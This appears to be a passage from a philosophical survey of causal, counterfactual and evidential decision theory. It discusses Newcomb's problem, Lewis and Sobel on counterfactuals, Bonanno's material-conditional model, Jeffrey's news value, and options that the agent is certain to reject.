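The value of q makes no difference to the choice between one box and two, but it can matter if she has other decisions to make at the same time. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, supposes that two-thirds of people take one box, so an agent who has not yet considered her own inclinations thinks the opaque box is probably full. She can also pay $900 to avoid a 50 per cent tax on her winnings. With q at 2/3, she expects the tax to exceed $300,000, so she pays the fee and takes both boxes. But her decision to take both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, in which case she has spent $900 to save $500 in tax.

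She could try to fix this by noticing which way she is leaning, revising her credences, and recalculating until the answer is stable, but it may never settle. In "Death in Damascus", a man learns that Death has predicted his movements and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. As soon as he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. He could choose at random, but Yudkowsky points out that he would then calculate a 50 per cent chance of survival and pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if he survives. Since Death will be there anyway, he is certain to lose the dollar.

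### Why the past has to stay fixed

Gibbard and Harper's formula supports taking both boxes only on one reading of its counterfactuals. Gallow imagines a perfect predictor and someone who took both boxes and left with $1,000. We can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire, or that if she had taken one box, that box would still have been empty and she would have nothing. Many people can hear both statements as true. The first reading backtracks, since it infers a different forecast from a different choice. An agent who used it in the formula would take one box, so causal decision theorists have to exclude it.

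Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, defends the exclusion with a football example. Pete Carroll, coach of the Seattle Seahawks, lost the 2015 Super Bowl after calling a pass on his team's last attacking play. He may later wonder what would have happened if he had called a run. He could ask what would have had to go differently earlier in the game for him to make that call, but to call better plays in future, he needs to know the effects of a run in the circumstances he actually faced. Carroll's case is easier than Newcomb's problem, though, because nobody had set up those circumstances in response to a forecast of his call.

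Lewis tried to exclude backtracking without mentioning causes. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the nearest possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where its if-clause is true. Nearness depends first on avoiding widespread violations of the laws of nature, then on matching the actual world exactly over as large a region as possible, and then on avoiding small violations. The nearest world where Carroll calls a run therefore matches ours until just before the call, when a small violation of law, or "miracle", changes his decision. Events follow the laws from there.

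The philosopher James Woodward objects that this kind of nearness is more natural to define in causal terms. Fernandes worries in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that adjusting the rules until they match our intuitions still doesn't explain why such counterfactuals should matter to a decision. Her own account of causation, which starts with deliberation, is one attempt to explain this.

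### Imaging and intervention

Imaging is a way of supposing that an agent does A. We take the probability of each world where she does something else and move it to the nearest world, or worlds, where she does A. Writing P_A for the resulting probabilities, the philosopher Howard Sobel and later Joyce define an act's score as follows:

U(A) = Σ_W P_A(W) × D(W)

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The table compares how her credences change when she learns that she will take one box and when she images on taking one box.

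| World | Initial credence | After learning "one box" | After imaging on "one box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | .495 | .99 | .50 |
| One box, empty | .005 | .01 | .50 |
| Both boxes, full | .005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | .495 | 0 | 0 |

Learning that she takes one box removes the worlds where she takes both and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Imaging instead moves the .495 probability of "both boxes, empty" to "one box, empty", because that change keeps the contents the same. Taking one box then has an expected value of 500,000, and by the same method taking both has an expected value of 501,000.

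Whether imaging excludes backtracking depends on which facts we hold fixed when judging which worlds are nearest. If we held the predictor's accuracy fixed, the .495 would move to "one box, full", and one-boxing would score 990,000 again.

With a causal graph, the agent makes that choice when she draws the arrows:

choice ← disposition → forecast → contents

To score an option, she intervenes on "choice", which removes the arrow from "disposition" to "choice". The probability that the box is full stays at .5, so the scores are again 500,000 and 501,000.

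Interventions and nearest worlds do not always produce the same counterfactuals. Stern cites a proof by Rachel Briggs that counterfactuals defined by interventions can violate modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". Suppose a captain signals, two executioners fire, and a prisoner dies. Each executioner fires only if the captain signals, and one shot is enough to kill. If we intervene to make executioner X fire, his shot no longer depends on the signal. It is therefore true that if X had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died. X did fire, so by modus ponens the prisoner would have died without the signal. But this is false, because without the signal neither executioner would have fired. The problem arises only when one counterfactual contains another, so it does not affect the simple counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's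 formula.

### Where Lewis and Sobel part

Lewis thought that his theory and Sobel's were almost equivalent. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) includes a 1982 letter in which Lewis discussed an exception. A soldier has excellent reason to trust news from the future that he will survive a coming battle. He must decide whether to spend all his money on armour, which would greatly improve his chances. Sobel's formula uses the chances of survival with and without armour, which favour buying it. Lewis's formula, taken literally, uses the soldier's confidence that he will survive, which makes armour look like a waste of money. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways" and did not want his theory to cover such cases.

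*The Faulty Signal Problem* (Listwa 2018) presents a case that does not involve chance. Bill has a remote control with two buttons, A and B, which sends a signal back in time. If he presses A, the remote works and sends the A-signal. If he had pressed B instead, it would have short-circuited and sent the B-signal. If he presses B, the remote short-circuits. If he had pressed A instead, the short circuit would still have been there, and the remote would have sent the B-signal.

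Suppose Bill presses A and the remote works. The true dependency hypothesis is then "A would send the A-signal, and B would send the B-signal". Lewis needs the value of pressing B if this hypothesis is true. But if Bill presses B and the remote sends the B-signal, the hypothesis is false, because pressing A would also have sent the B-signal. No possible world combines pressing B with this hypothesis, so Lewis's formula has no value to use. Sobel can move the probability of the world where Bill presses A to the world where he presses B and the remote short-circuits.

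In terms of the table for Newcomb's problem, Lewis assumed that choosing a column leaves the row unchanged, but Bill's choice changes the row as well. Lewis usually answered such gaps by saying that a rational agent never lowers the probability of an option combined with a hypothesis to exactly zero, but that does not help when the combination is impossible. Lewis could not easily dismiss the example as outlandish, because he accepted that causes might come after their effects.

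Listwa also describes a more ordinary difficulty, which arises once an agent is certain which option she took. The options she rejected then have probability zero, and Lewis's formula no longer assigns them a value. She could avoid this by always keeping a little doubt about what she did, but people do not seem to need such doubt to ask whether they chose well. Imaging still works because it can be applied to options with probability zero.

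### Dependence and actual causes

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that decision theory should use counterfactuals and that the resulting theory is better than causal decision theory "properly so-called". In one of his examples, you want a window broken, and somebody has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, but throwing takes effort. If a broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort is worth −1, throwing scores 9 and doing nothing scores 10. Hedden agrees that existing versions of causal decision theory favour doing nothing. But your throw would cause the window to break, so he thinks this verdict conflicts with their guiding idea, that we should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

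Gallow replies that "cause" has two meanings here. If you threw, your throw would be the *actual cause* of the breakage, since it would be what broke the window. But whether the window breaks doesn't *depend* on whether you throw. Gallow takes causal decision theory to be about dependence, which determines what is under your control. Actual causation matters more for responsibility, since you would owe the owner a new window if you threw.

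Christopher Hitchcock drew the same distinction in 2013. Philosophers who try to define actual causation by counterfactuals struggle with backup causes, because the effect would have occurred even without the actual cause. He pointed out that this difficulty does not arise for decisions. Brutus, for example, gains nothing by stabbing Caesar if he only wants Caesar dead and is sure that Cassius would otherwise kill him. Russell's causal series includes the actual cause but not what would happen without it, which Brutus needs to know when he deliberates.

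Hedden also argues that causal decision theory ignores acts that people value for themselves. Suppose you want to go for a walk before dinner and you also hope for cake rather than jelly, which your walk cannot affect. Going for a walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would ignore its value. Gallow answers that the outcomes in Lewis's formula include the act. If the walk and the cake are each worth 2 and cake is as likely as jelly, walking scores .5 × 4 + .5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home scores .5 × 2 + .5 × 0 = 1. (Hedden's remaining objection concerns bets on what the past and the laws of nature determine.)

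Hedden is right that the slogan "choose the act with the best effects" is misleading, but the formulas of causal decision theory do not follow it. The dispute is mostly about terminology, since some writers use "counterfactual" where others use "causal", as Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*. The one remaining substantive disagreement is about options with no definite outcome. Lewis assumed, with misgivings, that they would at least have definite chances, but Hedden doubts this.

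### What the agent could change

We have to decide what counts as a choice before we can ask what depends on it. Salamon's *Decision theory* analyses "could" and "would" with causal graphs. The things an agent *could* do are the values it tries out for one particular variable, and what *would* follow is the result of setting that variable and recalculating everything downstream. Salamon considers three candidates for the variable: the physical act, the physical make-up that produces the act, and the output of the abstract procedure the agent carries out. The table shows what each candidate leads to in a Newcomb's problem where the predictor has examined the agent's brain, and in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who follows the same procedure but has no physical connection with the agent.

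| What the agent changes | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act | Takes both boxes | Does not cooperate |
| Physical make-up | Takes one box | Does not cooperate |
| Output of the procedure | Takes one box | Cooperates |

If the agent changes its physical make-up, the forecast changes too, because the brain scan is downstream of that make-up. Taking one box then scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000, the same as the news values. But these scores still come from an intervention, so they can differ from the news values in other cases. One reader of Salamon's post imagines a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on each person's forehead, which happens to predict their choice perfectly. As long as none of the three variables affects the dot, all three kinds of agent take both boxes, whereas the news value still favours taking one.

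Salamon adds that the agent must treat whichever variable it sets as uncorrelated with everything except that variable's effects. All three approaches therefore exclude backtracking, but from different starting points.

Causal decision theorists can agree that physical make-up matters and still recommend taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes his forecast. But they hold that once the boxes are on the table, it is too late to influence him, so the agent should take both. An agent who can still train her dispositions has different options from one who can only choose which boxes to take.

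Changing the output of a procedure requires more knowledge. The agent must know which other people or machines follow the same procedure, and what would be true if the procedure gave a different answer. But mathematics determines a procedure's output for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory, which imagines changing a procedure's output, on the grounds that its agents do better against accurate predictors, but concedes that a full version needs a theory of such "logical counterfactuals" and of when two algorithms are similar.

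### Dependence without a mechanism

An agent who uses any of these formulas needs a view about what would follow from every option, including the ones she rejects. She does not need to know how those outcomes would come about. For example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely on brain scans, interviews or reports from friends. Taking both boxes still scores 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, as long as the opaque box's contents do not depend on her act.

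*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) describes a dependency hypothesis as a complete specification of how the things the agent *cares about* might depend on her act. In a letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis considered replacing these with "full" hypotheses about how everything depends on her act, but concluded that the scores would be the same because the original hypotheses already cover every kind of dependence she cares about. Details of a mechanism affect the calculation only if they change her credences about what would follow from an option.

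For a single decision, even Lewis's rows contain more than she needs. The asbestos figures from Ted's case, for example, fit either of these divisions of the population:

| How illness depends on exposure | Division 1 | Division 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | 6% | 0% |
| Ill only if exposed | 5% | 11% |
| Ill only if not exposed | 0% | 6% |
| Healthy either way | 89% | 83% |

Both divisions imply an 11 per cent risk with exposure and a 6 per cent risk without it. Someone deciding whether to take a job with asbestos will therefore score her options the same under either division, unless she also cares whether she would have been better off choosing differently. Otherwise she needs only the probability of each outcome under each option, which is the "map" that Cheryl could have without a full causal model.

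She does need some causal knowledge to get the map right. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she has to know that the predictor filled the box or left it empty before she chose and cannot change it afterwards. More detailed models are also useful if she will learn from the result and choose again. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model an agent who assigns probabilities to rival causal models, chooses on that basis, and revises the probabilities after seeing the result. Because each causal model covers all the options, the result of the option she takes can change what she expects from those she rejected. She could not work out that revision from a map alone if it lists each option's outcomes separately.

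## Scoring options without counterfactuals

Causal decision theorists assume that the agent has beliefs about what would happen if she took each option. Some philosophers think she needs less than this. Ramsey and Bonanno let her use "if" sentences that aren't about counterfactual situations, and Richard Jeffrey gave her only conditional probabilities. All three have to explain how she distinguishes an option that would bring about a good outcome from one that is only a sign of it, and that explanation can reintroduce causal information.

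### Ramsey's disjunction

In a passage that Price quotes from the 1929 manuscript, Ramsey thinks that when we deliberate and reach a definite answer of the form "If I do p, q will result", we can read it as the material conditional "Either not-p or q". This disjunction is unusual because the agent isn't trying to find out whether p is true, since she has the power to make it true or false. People sometimes treat their own conduct as something to find out, as when someone wonders whether she will keep up a new habit, but Ramsey thinks she can do this only by dissociating herself from her future self.

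Often the answer is less definite, and the agent thinks only that q would *probably* result. Ramsey points out that this probability is her degree of belief in q given p, not her degree of belief in the disjunction. The commuter's choice illustrates how much this matters. She puts the chance of a clear road at .8 if she leaves at four and .3 if she leaves at five. Suppose she also thinks it 90 per cent likely that she will leave at four. The probability of a disjunction is

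P(not-p or q) = 1 − P(p) × P(not-q given p)

Her degree of belief in "either I don't leave at four or the road is clear" is 1 − .9 × .2 = .82, and in "either I don't leave at five or the road is clear" it is 1 − .1 × .7 = .93. If she used these figures, leaving at five would look like the better way to get a clear road, merely because she is unlikely to do it. Her degrees of belief in a clear road *given* each departure time don't have this fault. Ramsey adds that she can have them without a definite degree of belief about which option she will take.

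Degrees of belief in q given p are conditional probabilities, though, and Cheryl went wrong about her banana by relying on these. Ramsey avoids this error by claiming that a deliberating agent treats her present act as irrelevant to the past, so Cheryl no longer takes eating a banana as a sign of potassium deficiency. This has the same effect as removing the arrow into "banana" in a causal model, so Ramsey's account is only as good as his reasons for the claim.

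Price concludes that decision theory can start from these simple hypotheticals and explain counterfactuals later. He credits the psychologist Alison Gopnik with a similar idea. As he reports it, people use their skill at hypotheticals when they face a real choice, but they can also use it "offline" by imagining that they face one, and counterfactuals are a by-product of this skill.

Gopnik's own wording is less helpful to him. In an extract on her publisher Macmillan's website, she describes counterfactuals about the past as a burden that comes with having counterfactuals about the future, so in her usage the thoughts that guide a decision are already counterfactual. She doesn't suggest that planners can do without causal models either. *The power of possibility* (2012), which she co-wrote, proposes that such models are what allow organisms to consider a wide range of possible outcomes when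 they plan. In *Considering Counterfactuals*, she and Caren Walker suggest that causal reasoning may underlie the ability to imagine possible worlds, and that imagining alternatives may in turn help children learn about causes.

It is also uncertain whether Ramsey meant to leave counterfactuals out. Philosophers derive the "Ramsey test" for conditionals from a footnote in his manuscript. Roughly, the test is to add the if-clause to your beliefs and see whether you would then accept the rest. Sisti and Günther report in *Ramsey's counterfactuals* that most scholars think the test covers only conditionals whose if-clause has some probability of being true. Sisti argues in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* that Ramsey also sketches an account of counterfactuals in the footnote.

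### Indicatives that give bad advice

Keith DeRose argued in 2010 that the conditionals we use in deliberation are indicatives, such as "if I take a cab, I won't be late". He groups "if I were to take a cab, I wouldn't be late" with these indicatives. However, many reasonable indicatives make bad advice. Krzyżanowska's *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) describes Charlie, whose friend sees him at a Maserati dealership and says that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel. The friend has good grounds for saying this, but Charlie is short of money and would be foolish to buy the car in order to afford the hotel.

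The best-known example is Allan Gibbard's card game, which Bonanno simplifies to three cards numbered 1 to 3. Pete holds the 1 and Gus holds the 2. Pete has won $1,000. He can quit and keep it, or play, which doubles his money if his card is higher than Gus's and loses it all if his card is lower. Zack has seen only Gus's card, and he is certain that Pete won't play if he knows he has the lower card. He writes, "If Pete plays, he will win." Jack has seen both cards and writes, "If Pete plays, he will lose." Neither has made a mistake, but only Jack's note would help Pete.

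DeRose argues that a conditional is useful in deliberation only if it does not depend on backtracking. Zack backtracks when he reasons that if Pete plays, it will be because he has the higher card. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* quotes DeRose's own example of Sophie, who may train for the clergy or join the army. Choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that kills people before 40. She can accept "if I go to seminary, I will probably die young", but only by reasoning back from her choice to her genes and then forward to her death, so the conditional gives her no reason to join the army.

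Sophie can follow DeRose's rule without using a counterfactual. But she has to know that her genes come before her choice in the causal order, so the rule uses causal knowledge to filter indicative conditionals.

The rule may also reject the wrong sentences. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* points out that an observer could reach Zack's conclusion without backtracking, by reasoning from Pete's method of finding out the cards and playing only if his is higher. On this view, Zack's note is useless to Pete because it holds only while he ignores it. If he played *because* the note predicted a win, he would have abandoned the method that made the prediction reasonable. The same discussion includes a case where backtracking seems harmless. Someone who believes that people should visit an exhibition only out of love for the art realises that if she goes, it will be out of snobbery, so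 she stays at home. Krzyżanowska agrees that backtracking is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a conditional useless, and looks for an explanation in how people infer one part of a conditional from the other.

The word "were" may help distinguish the conditionals that are suited to deliberation from those that aren't. DeRose (2012) holds that "if the house were not to be painted, it would look shabby" differs in literal content from "if the house is not painted, it will look shabby", in ways that matter for deliberation. His earlier paper described "were" as marking conditionals that rest on the right sort of grounds, but an agent who recognizes the difference still needs to know which grounds are right.

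### Bonanno's four worlds

Bonanno goes further than DeRose and proposes that material conditionals are enough. He offers a way of modelling deliberation and tests it on examples. His hotel guest, Bob, is in Italy, where the "c" on the right-hand tap stands for *caldo*, "hot". Four possible worlds cover everything that might happen:

| World | Plumbing | Bob turns | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Left cold, right hot | Left | Cold |
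| β | Left hot, right cold | Left | Hot |
| γ | Left hot, right cold | Right | Cold |
| δ | Left cold, right hot | Right | Hot |

Bob has misread the label, so he considers only β and γ possible. "If Bob turns left, the water is hot" is true in β because the water is hot, and true in γ because he doesn't turn left. "If Bob turns right, the water is cold" is also true in both worlds, so Bob believes both sentences. Bonanno calls him rational if he believes that one act leads to z and another to z′, likes z at least as much as z′, and takes the first act. Turning the left tap is rational by this definition, even though the real world will then be α.

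The method assumes that, for every available act, the agent considers possible at least one world in which he takes it. Bonanno labels this assumption A1. For Bob, β is such a world for the left tap and γ is one for the right.

Suppose A1 doesn't hold and Bob has perversely settled on the right tap, so that γ is the only world he considers possible. He believes "if right, then cold", and every conditional about the left tap is trivially true for him, just as it would be after the choice. He therefore believes both "if left, then cold" and "if left, then hot". Given the first, turning the right tap passes the test of rationality, because the left tap would be no better. But the second would count against his choice.

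Bonanno accepts that material conditionals fail once the agent has chosen. After Bob chooses a tap, he may say "if I were to turn the other tap, I would get cold water" if and only if he believed the matching material conditional beforehand. This counterfactual restates his earlier belief and doesn't involve nearest worlds. It works as long as nothing surprises him. If he turns the left tap expecting hot water and it runs cold, he will probably stop believing that the right tap runs cold, though he might instead decide that the hot water has run out.

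### Beliefs that Bonanno excludes

A1 does not prevent an agent from confusing signs with causes. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem considers only two worlds possible. In one, she takes one box and the opaque box is full, and in the other, she takes both and it is empty. She satisfies A1, and she believes "if I take one box, I will get the million" and "if I take both, I will get only $1,000", so taking one box would pass Bonanno's test.

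A second condition, which he calls independence, rules out her beliefs. If the agent thinks an environment is possible together with one of her acts, she must think it possible together with every other act. She therefore has to add the two missing worlds, a full box when she takes both and an empty box when she takes only one. Taking both boxes then leaves her richer in each environment. The verdict changes because of the limits on what she may believe about her act and her surroundings, not because the material conditional changes meaning.

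Independence also explains why Pete shouldn't adopt Zack's beliefs. Zack thinks Pete holds the 3 in the world where he plays and the 1 in the world where he quits. This is sensible for a spectator, but if Pete believed the same, he would believe that his card depended on his decision.

When the agent has probabilities, Bonanno requires each environment to have the same probability whichever act she supposes. Outcomes can still vary with the act. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that she has a gene that makes smoking cause cancer, and that cancer has no other cause. Her chance of cancer is then 70 per cent if she smokes and zero if she does not. Bonanno assigns no probability to the conditional "if she smokes, she will get cancer", because he doesn't give agents probabilities for their own current choices.

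Andy Egan devised cases in 2007 that seem to count against this kind of independence. In one of them, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. If he starts out confident that he isn't one, pressing has the higher causal score. Egan thinks Paul shouldn't press, because pressing would be evidence that he was about to kill himself.

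Bonanno replies with a longer story. Paul reviews his life, concludes that he isn't a psychopath, and is about to press. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath had been certain that he wasn't one, whereas only a fraction q of other people had been certain. If p is the proportion of psychopaths in the population, the probability that a person with Paul's certainty is a psychopath is

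p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p and q are both .01, this is about .5, and Paul decides not to press. His friend reads on. When the experimenter offered the participants a fake button, all the psychopaths pressed it. Paul's plan not to press now seems to prove that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press after all. Bonanno thinks this circle is a strong reason not to let agents treat their acts or beliefs as evidence, and that Paul should consider only the base rate, p.

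The ban on using beliefs as evidence seems too strict. Paul was certain that he wasn't a psychopath before he heard about the study, and that certainty is evidence about him, just as a symptom would be, whatever he decides. His reasoning becomes circular only when he treats his plan as evidence. Bonanno expects some readers to disagree with him here.

Bonanno can also represent a gene that makes people *want* to smoke. He lets the utility of smoking depend on the environment, so that it is higher in worlds where the agent has the gene. But an agent who notices how much she wants to smoke could then infer something about her genes, and Bonanno leaves what she knows about this to future research.

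### The causal map inside the worlds

The main objection to Bonanno concerns the source of his worlds. He builds them with a function R that gives an outcome for every pair of act and environment:

| | Left cold, right hot | Left hot, right cold |
|---|---|---|
| Bob turns left | Cold | Hot |
| Bob turns right | Hot | Cold |

Each column lists what both taps would do, including the one Bob leaves alone. The columns are what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Bonanno describes R as the objective causal link from act and environment to outcome, and assumes that an agent who is wrong about the result of an act must be wrong about the environment. So Bob knows R perfectly and is mistaken only about which column he is in. He doesn't need a counterfactual because the worlds β and γ have the same plumbing, and γ shows what the right-hand tap does with that plumbing.

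Bonanno doesn't deny this. He says that conditionals matter to decisions because they capture how outcomes depend causally on acts, and that his set of worlds encodes this dependence. He is concerned with how much logic a theory of deliberation requires. Counterfactuals of Lewis's kind require modal logic and a ranking of all worlds by their similarity to each world, while material conditionals require only elementary logic and sets of worlds. He compares his result to replacing a proof that uses advanced mathematics with one that uses simple tools. It doesn't matter to him whether Bob thinks in material conditionals.

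Bonanno's aim is reasonable, and he achieves it for agents who satisfy his two conditions. But one of his reviewers remarked that we could read an ordinary decision table as a list of counterfactuals, and the same is true of the table for R. Bonanno shows that an agent can use a causal map without the logic of counterfactuals, but not that she can choose well without the map.

### Jeffrey's evidential theory

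Jeffrey's theory has no function like R. Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest news value, V, which weights outcomes by conditional probability. Vassend writes that defenders of the theory have often found causation metaphysically suspect and wanted to reduce or remove its role in decisions.

The theory seems to imply that Cheryl should avoid bananas. Its defenders reply that she knows more about herself than the statistics include. Ellery Eells developed this reply in 1982, using the case of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. If the gene leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", an agent who feels the urge already has the evidence of the gene that smoking would otherwise provide.

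Suppose that Cheryl's deficiency affects her breakfast only by making her crave bananas. She has the craving with probability .9 when she is deficient and .1 when she is not, and she usually, but not always, acts on it. She notices whether she has it before she decides. Her scores are then as follows:

| What she notices | Probability of a migraine, whatever she eats | Score for eating | Score for abstaining |
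|---|---|---|---|
| A craving | .65 | −12.1 | −13.1 |
| No craving | .12 | −1.4 | −2.4 |

A craving is bad news, but eating the banana is not further bad news. In both rows, eating scores 1 more than abstaining, the same difference as in the causal model. Cheryl doesn't have to know that the deficiency causes the craving, but she does have to take account of everything she has noticed about herself.

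Vassend says this defence in effect holds the common causes of act and outcome fixed. That is a little unfair to an agent who conditions on all her evidence, because she doesn't need to identify the causes. But the defence works only if the deficiency affects her choice solely through the craving. If the deficiency also makes her absent-minded, and absent-minded people reach for whatever is in the fruit bowl, then eating a banana remains a sign of a migraine unless she notices her absent-mindedness too. And to learn how often people like her have migraines with and without eating a banana, she must decide who counts as like her. As in Cartwright's Berkeley example, she will probably need causal beliefs to decide that well.

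Under Jeffrey's own remedy, ratifiability, the agent conditions on having *decided* on an option and checks whether she would still prefer to perform it. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box. If the predictor foresaw her decision, the opaque box is probably full whether or not she carries it out, so taking both would bring her more, and her decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both, she has no reason to change her mind. For this test she needs the probability of each outcome given that she decides on one option and then performs another. People rarely do this, so she will have few records of it and will probably rely on what she thinks the predictor responds to.

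Many evidentialists think taking one box is right in Newcomb's problem, so they don't want such a remedy there. They use these defences for cases like Cheryl's.

### Leaving the computer alone

Vassend's objection rests on an example without predictors or common causes. In it, your computer freezes about once every three weeks, so you think there is a 2/3 chance that it will run properly next week. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, because doing so will not affect how it runs and tinkering will probably make it worse.

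An evidentialist would naturally express the first reason by saying that the probability that the computer runs well, given that you leave it alone, equals its overall probability. The second is that its probability given tinkering is lower. But the overall probability is an average:

P(runs well) = P(runs well given leaving it) × P(leaving it) + P(runs well given tinkering) × P(tinkering)

Suppose the chance of a good week is 2/3 if you leave the computer alone and 1/2 if you tinker, and there is a 30 per cent chance you will tinker. The average is .7 × .667 + .3 × .5, or about .62, which contradicts the overall figure of .67. Other numbers lead to the same problem, because an average can't equal its highest value if a lower one has any weight. Vassend concludes that in evidential decision theory, the best act can never be one that the agent thinks has no influence on the outcome.

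He wants the proof to hold even for agents who assign no probabilities to their own acts, so he requires only that *some* set of such probabilities fit the agent's other beliefs. A set that gives leaving the computer alone probability 1 does fit, so deriving the contradiction also requires assuming that tinkering has some chance. Someone still making up her mind would normally accept this assumption, but an agent certain that she will not tinker can hold both beliefs without contradiction.

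The causal theory avoids the contradiction by using one probability distribution for the system when nobody interferes and a different one for each intervention. Vassend illustrates this with an abstract system, which we can picture as a heater that should be on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Suppose half the days are cold and a thermostat makes the right choice on 90 per cent of days, so the house is comfortable with probability .9. If someone forces the heater to stay on, or to stay off, its state no longer depends on the weather and the probability falls to .5. Going to the cinema leaves the original distribution unchanged, so the causal theory recommends it.

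An evidentialist can reach the same verdict by denying the first reason and saying that leaving the computer alone makes a good week *more* probable than it was overall. Vassend accepts that this is consistent but thinks it has a drawback. You could no longer set your overall probability of a good week to 2/3 from how the computer has behaved, because that probability would depend on how likely you are to tinker.

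The disadvantage seems small. The computer ran well in two weeks out of three *while you were leaving it alone*, so an evidentialist can say that 2/3 was always the probability that it runs well given that you leave it alone. She still compares 2/3 with 1/2 and leaves the computer alone. Vassend makes a better point, which is that people who have no figures often reason directly from the thought that doing nothing changes nothing, and the evidential theory has no simple way to express this. It does not follow that the theory recommends the wrong act.

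Some evidentialists make the bolder reply that their theory only requires people to use conditional probabilities, however they arrive at them. Vassend answers that this would make the dispute empty, because anyone could set her probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer given do(smoking), and the two theories would then always agree. If so, conditional probabilities are an adequate format for storing what an agent expects from an option. It remains open whether she can fill them in correctly without causal knowledge, and the evidentialist defence settles this only for agents who know their own reasons very well.

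### What each method stores about a rejected option

An agent using any of these methods must consider the options she will reject. The methods differ in what information she must keep about each option and in what stops her from treating signs as causes.

| Method | What the agent stores about a rejected option | What keeps out misleading correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Her degree of belief in each outcome given the option | She treats her act as irrelevant to the past |
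| DeRose | An indicative conditional and her grounds for it | She rejects conditionals with backtracking grounds |
| Bonanno | The option's outcome in every environment she thinks possible | She thinks the same environments possible under every option |
| Jeffrey | The probability of each outcome given the option and what she knows about herself | She is aware of the reasons that incline her to act |

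Bonanno's agent stores the most, which helps her if the result of one option is informative about another. Suppose Bob is 80 per cent sure that the left tap is the hot one. He turns it and gets cold water. If he has stored what both taps do under each arrangement of the plumbing, he can rule out one arrangement and conclude that the right tap is hot. If he has stored only each tap's chance of giving hot water, 80 per cent for the left and 20 per cent for the right, the cold water gives him no reason to change the figure for the right. Ramsey's or Jeffrey's agent could draw Bob's conclusion only if she also had beliefs about how the plumbing links what the two taps do.

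## Options the agent is certain it will reject

Bob's beliefs about the plumbing could guide him only because he thought he might turn either tap. People also reject options to which they give no chance at all. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines a restaurant that serves red wine, white wine and a shot of petrol. A diner there may be certain that he won't drink the petrol, because it would make him ill. He therefore has a forecast for an act with probability zero, which the usual formula for conditional probability can't provide:

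P(ill given petrol) = P(ill and petrol) / P(petrol) = 0 / 0

With material conditionals he gets too many forecasts, as Bob did once he had settled on the right tap. "If I drink the petrol, I will fall ill" and "if I drink the petrol, I will have the best evening of my life" are both trivially true for him.

In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) takes the relevant beliefs to be those the agent has before she chooses. This helps with a diner who becomes certain that he won't have white wine only when he orders red. It doesn't help with petrol, because he was already certain before choosing that he wouldn't drink it.

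The two problems don't always occur together. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes having probability zero from being ruled out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but sequences in which it doesn't are logically possible. Levi calls a proposition a serious possibility if it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. An option can have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. Material conditionals about it are then informative, because the agent considers worlds in which she takes it, but the ratio for calculating probabilities conditional on it is still 0/0.

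### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

Hájek would rather drop the ratio formula and treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did. If you have no probability for a proposition G, the probability of G given G should still be 1, but the formula leaves it undefined. If conditional probabilities are basic, the diner can hold that illness is 99 per cent likely given petrol.

The other rules of probability hardly constrain this figure. They require that P(ill and petrol) equal P(ill given petrol) × P(petrol), and when P(petrol) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(ill given petrol). A diner who put the chance of illness given petrol at 1 per cent would be equally coherent. He has to get the right figure from somewhere else, most obviously from what he knows about the effects of petrol.

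An agent that relies on basic conditional probabilities can also mistake signs for causes. If the diner imagines learning that he drank the shot, he might conclude that the glass had held apple juice and the waiter was joking, since he would never knowingly drink petrol. He would then consider illness unlikely given that he drinks. The surer he is that he would never do something, the stranger the circumstances he has to infer when he supposes he did. To decide, he needs to know what the liquid actually in the glass would do to him.

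### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Some philosophers object to giving an agent any probabilities for her present options. Carl Ginet held that nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it, and Wolfgang Spohn thought it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's control. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. His weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, much as Bonanno assumes, and his strong thesis is that she should not assign her options probabilities at all.

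Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, admits that people can be quite sure they won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. He treats tomorrow's decision as if a different agent were making it.

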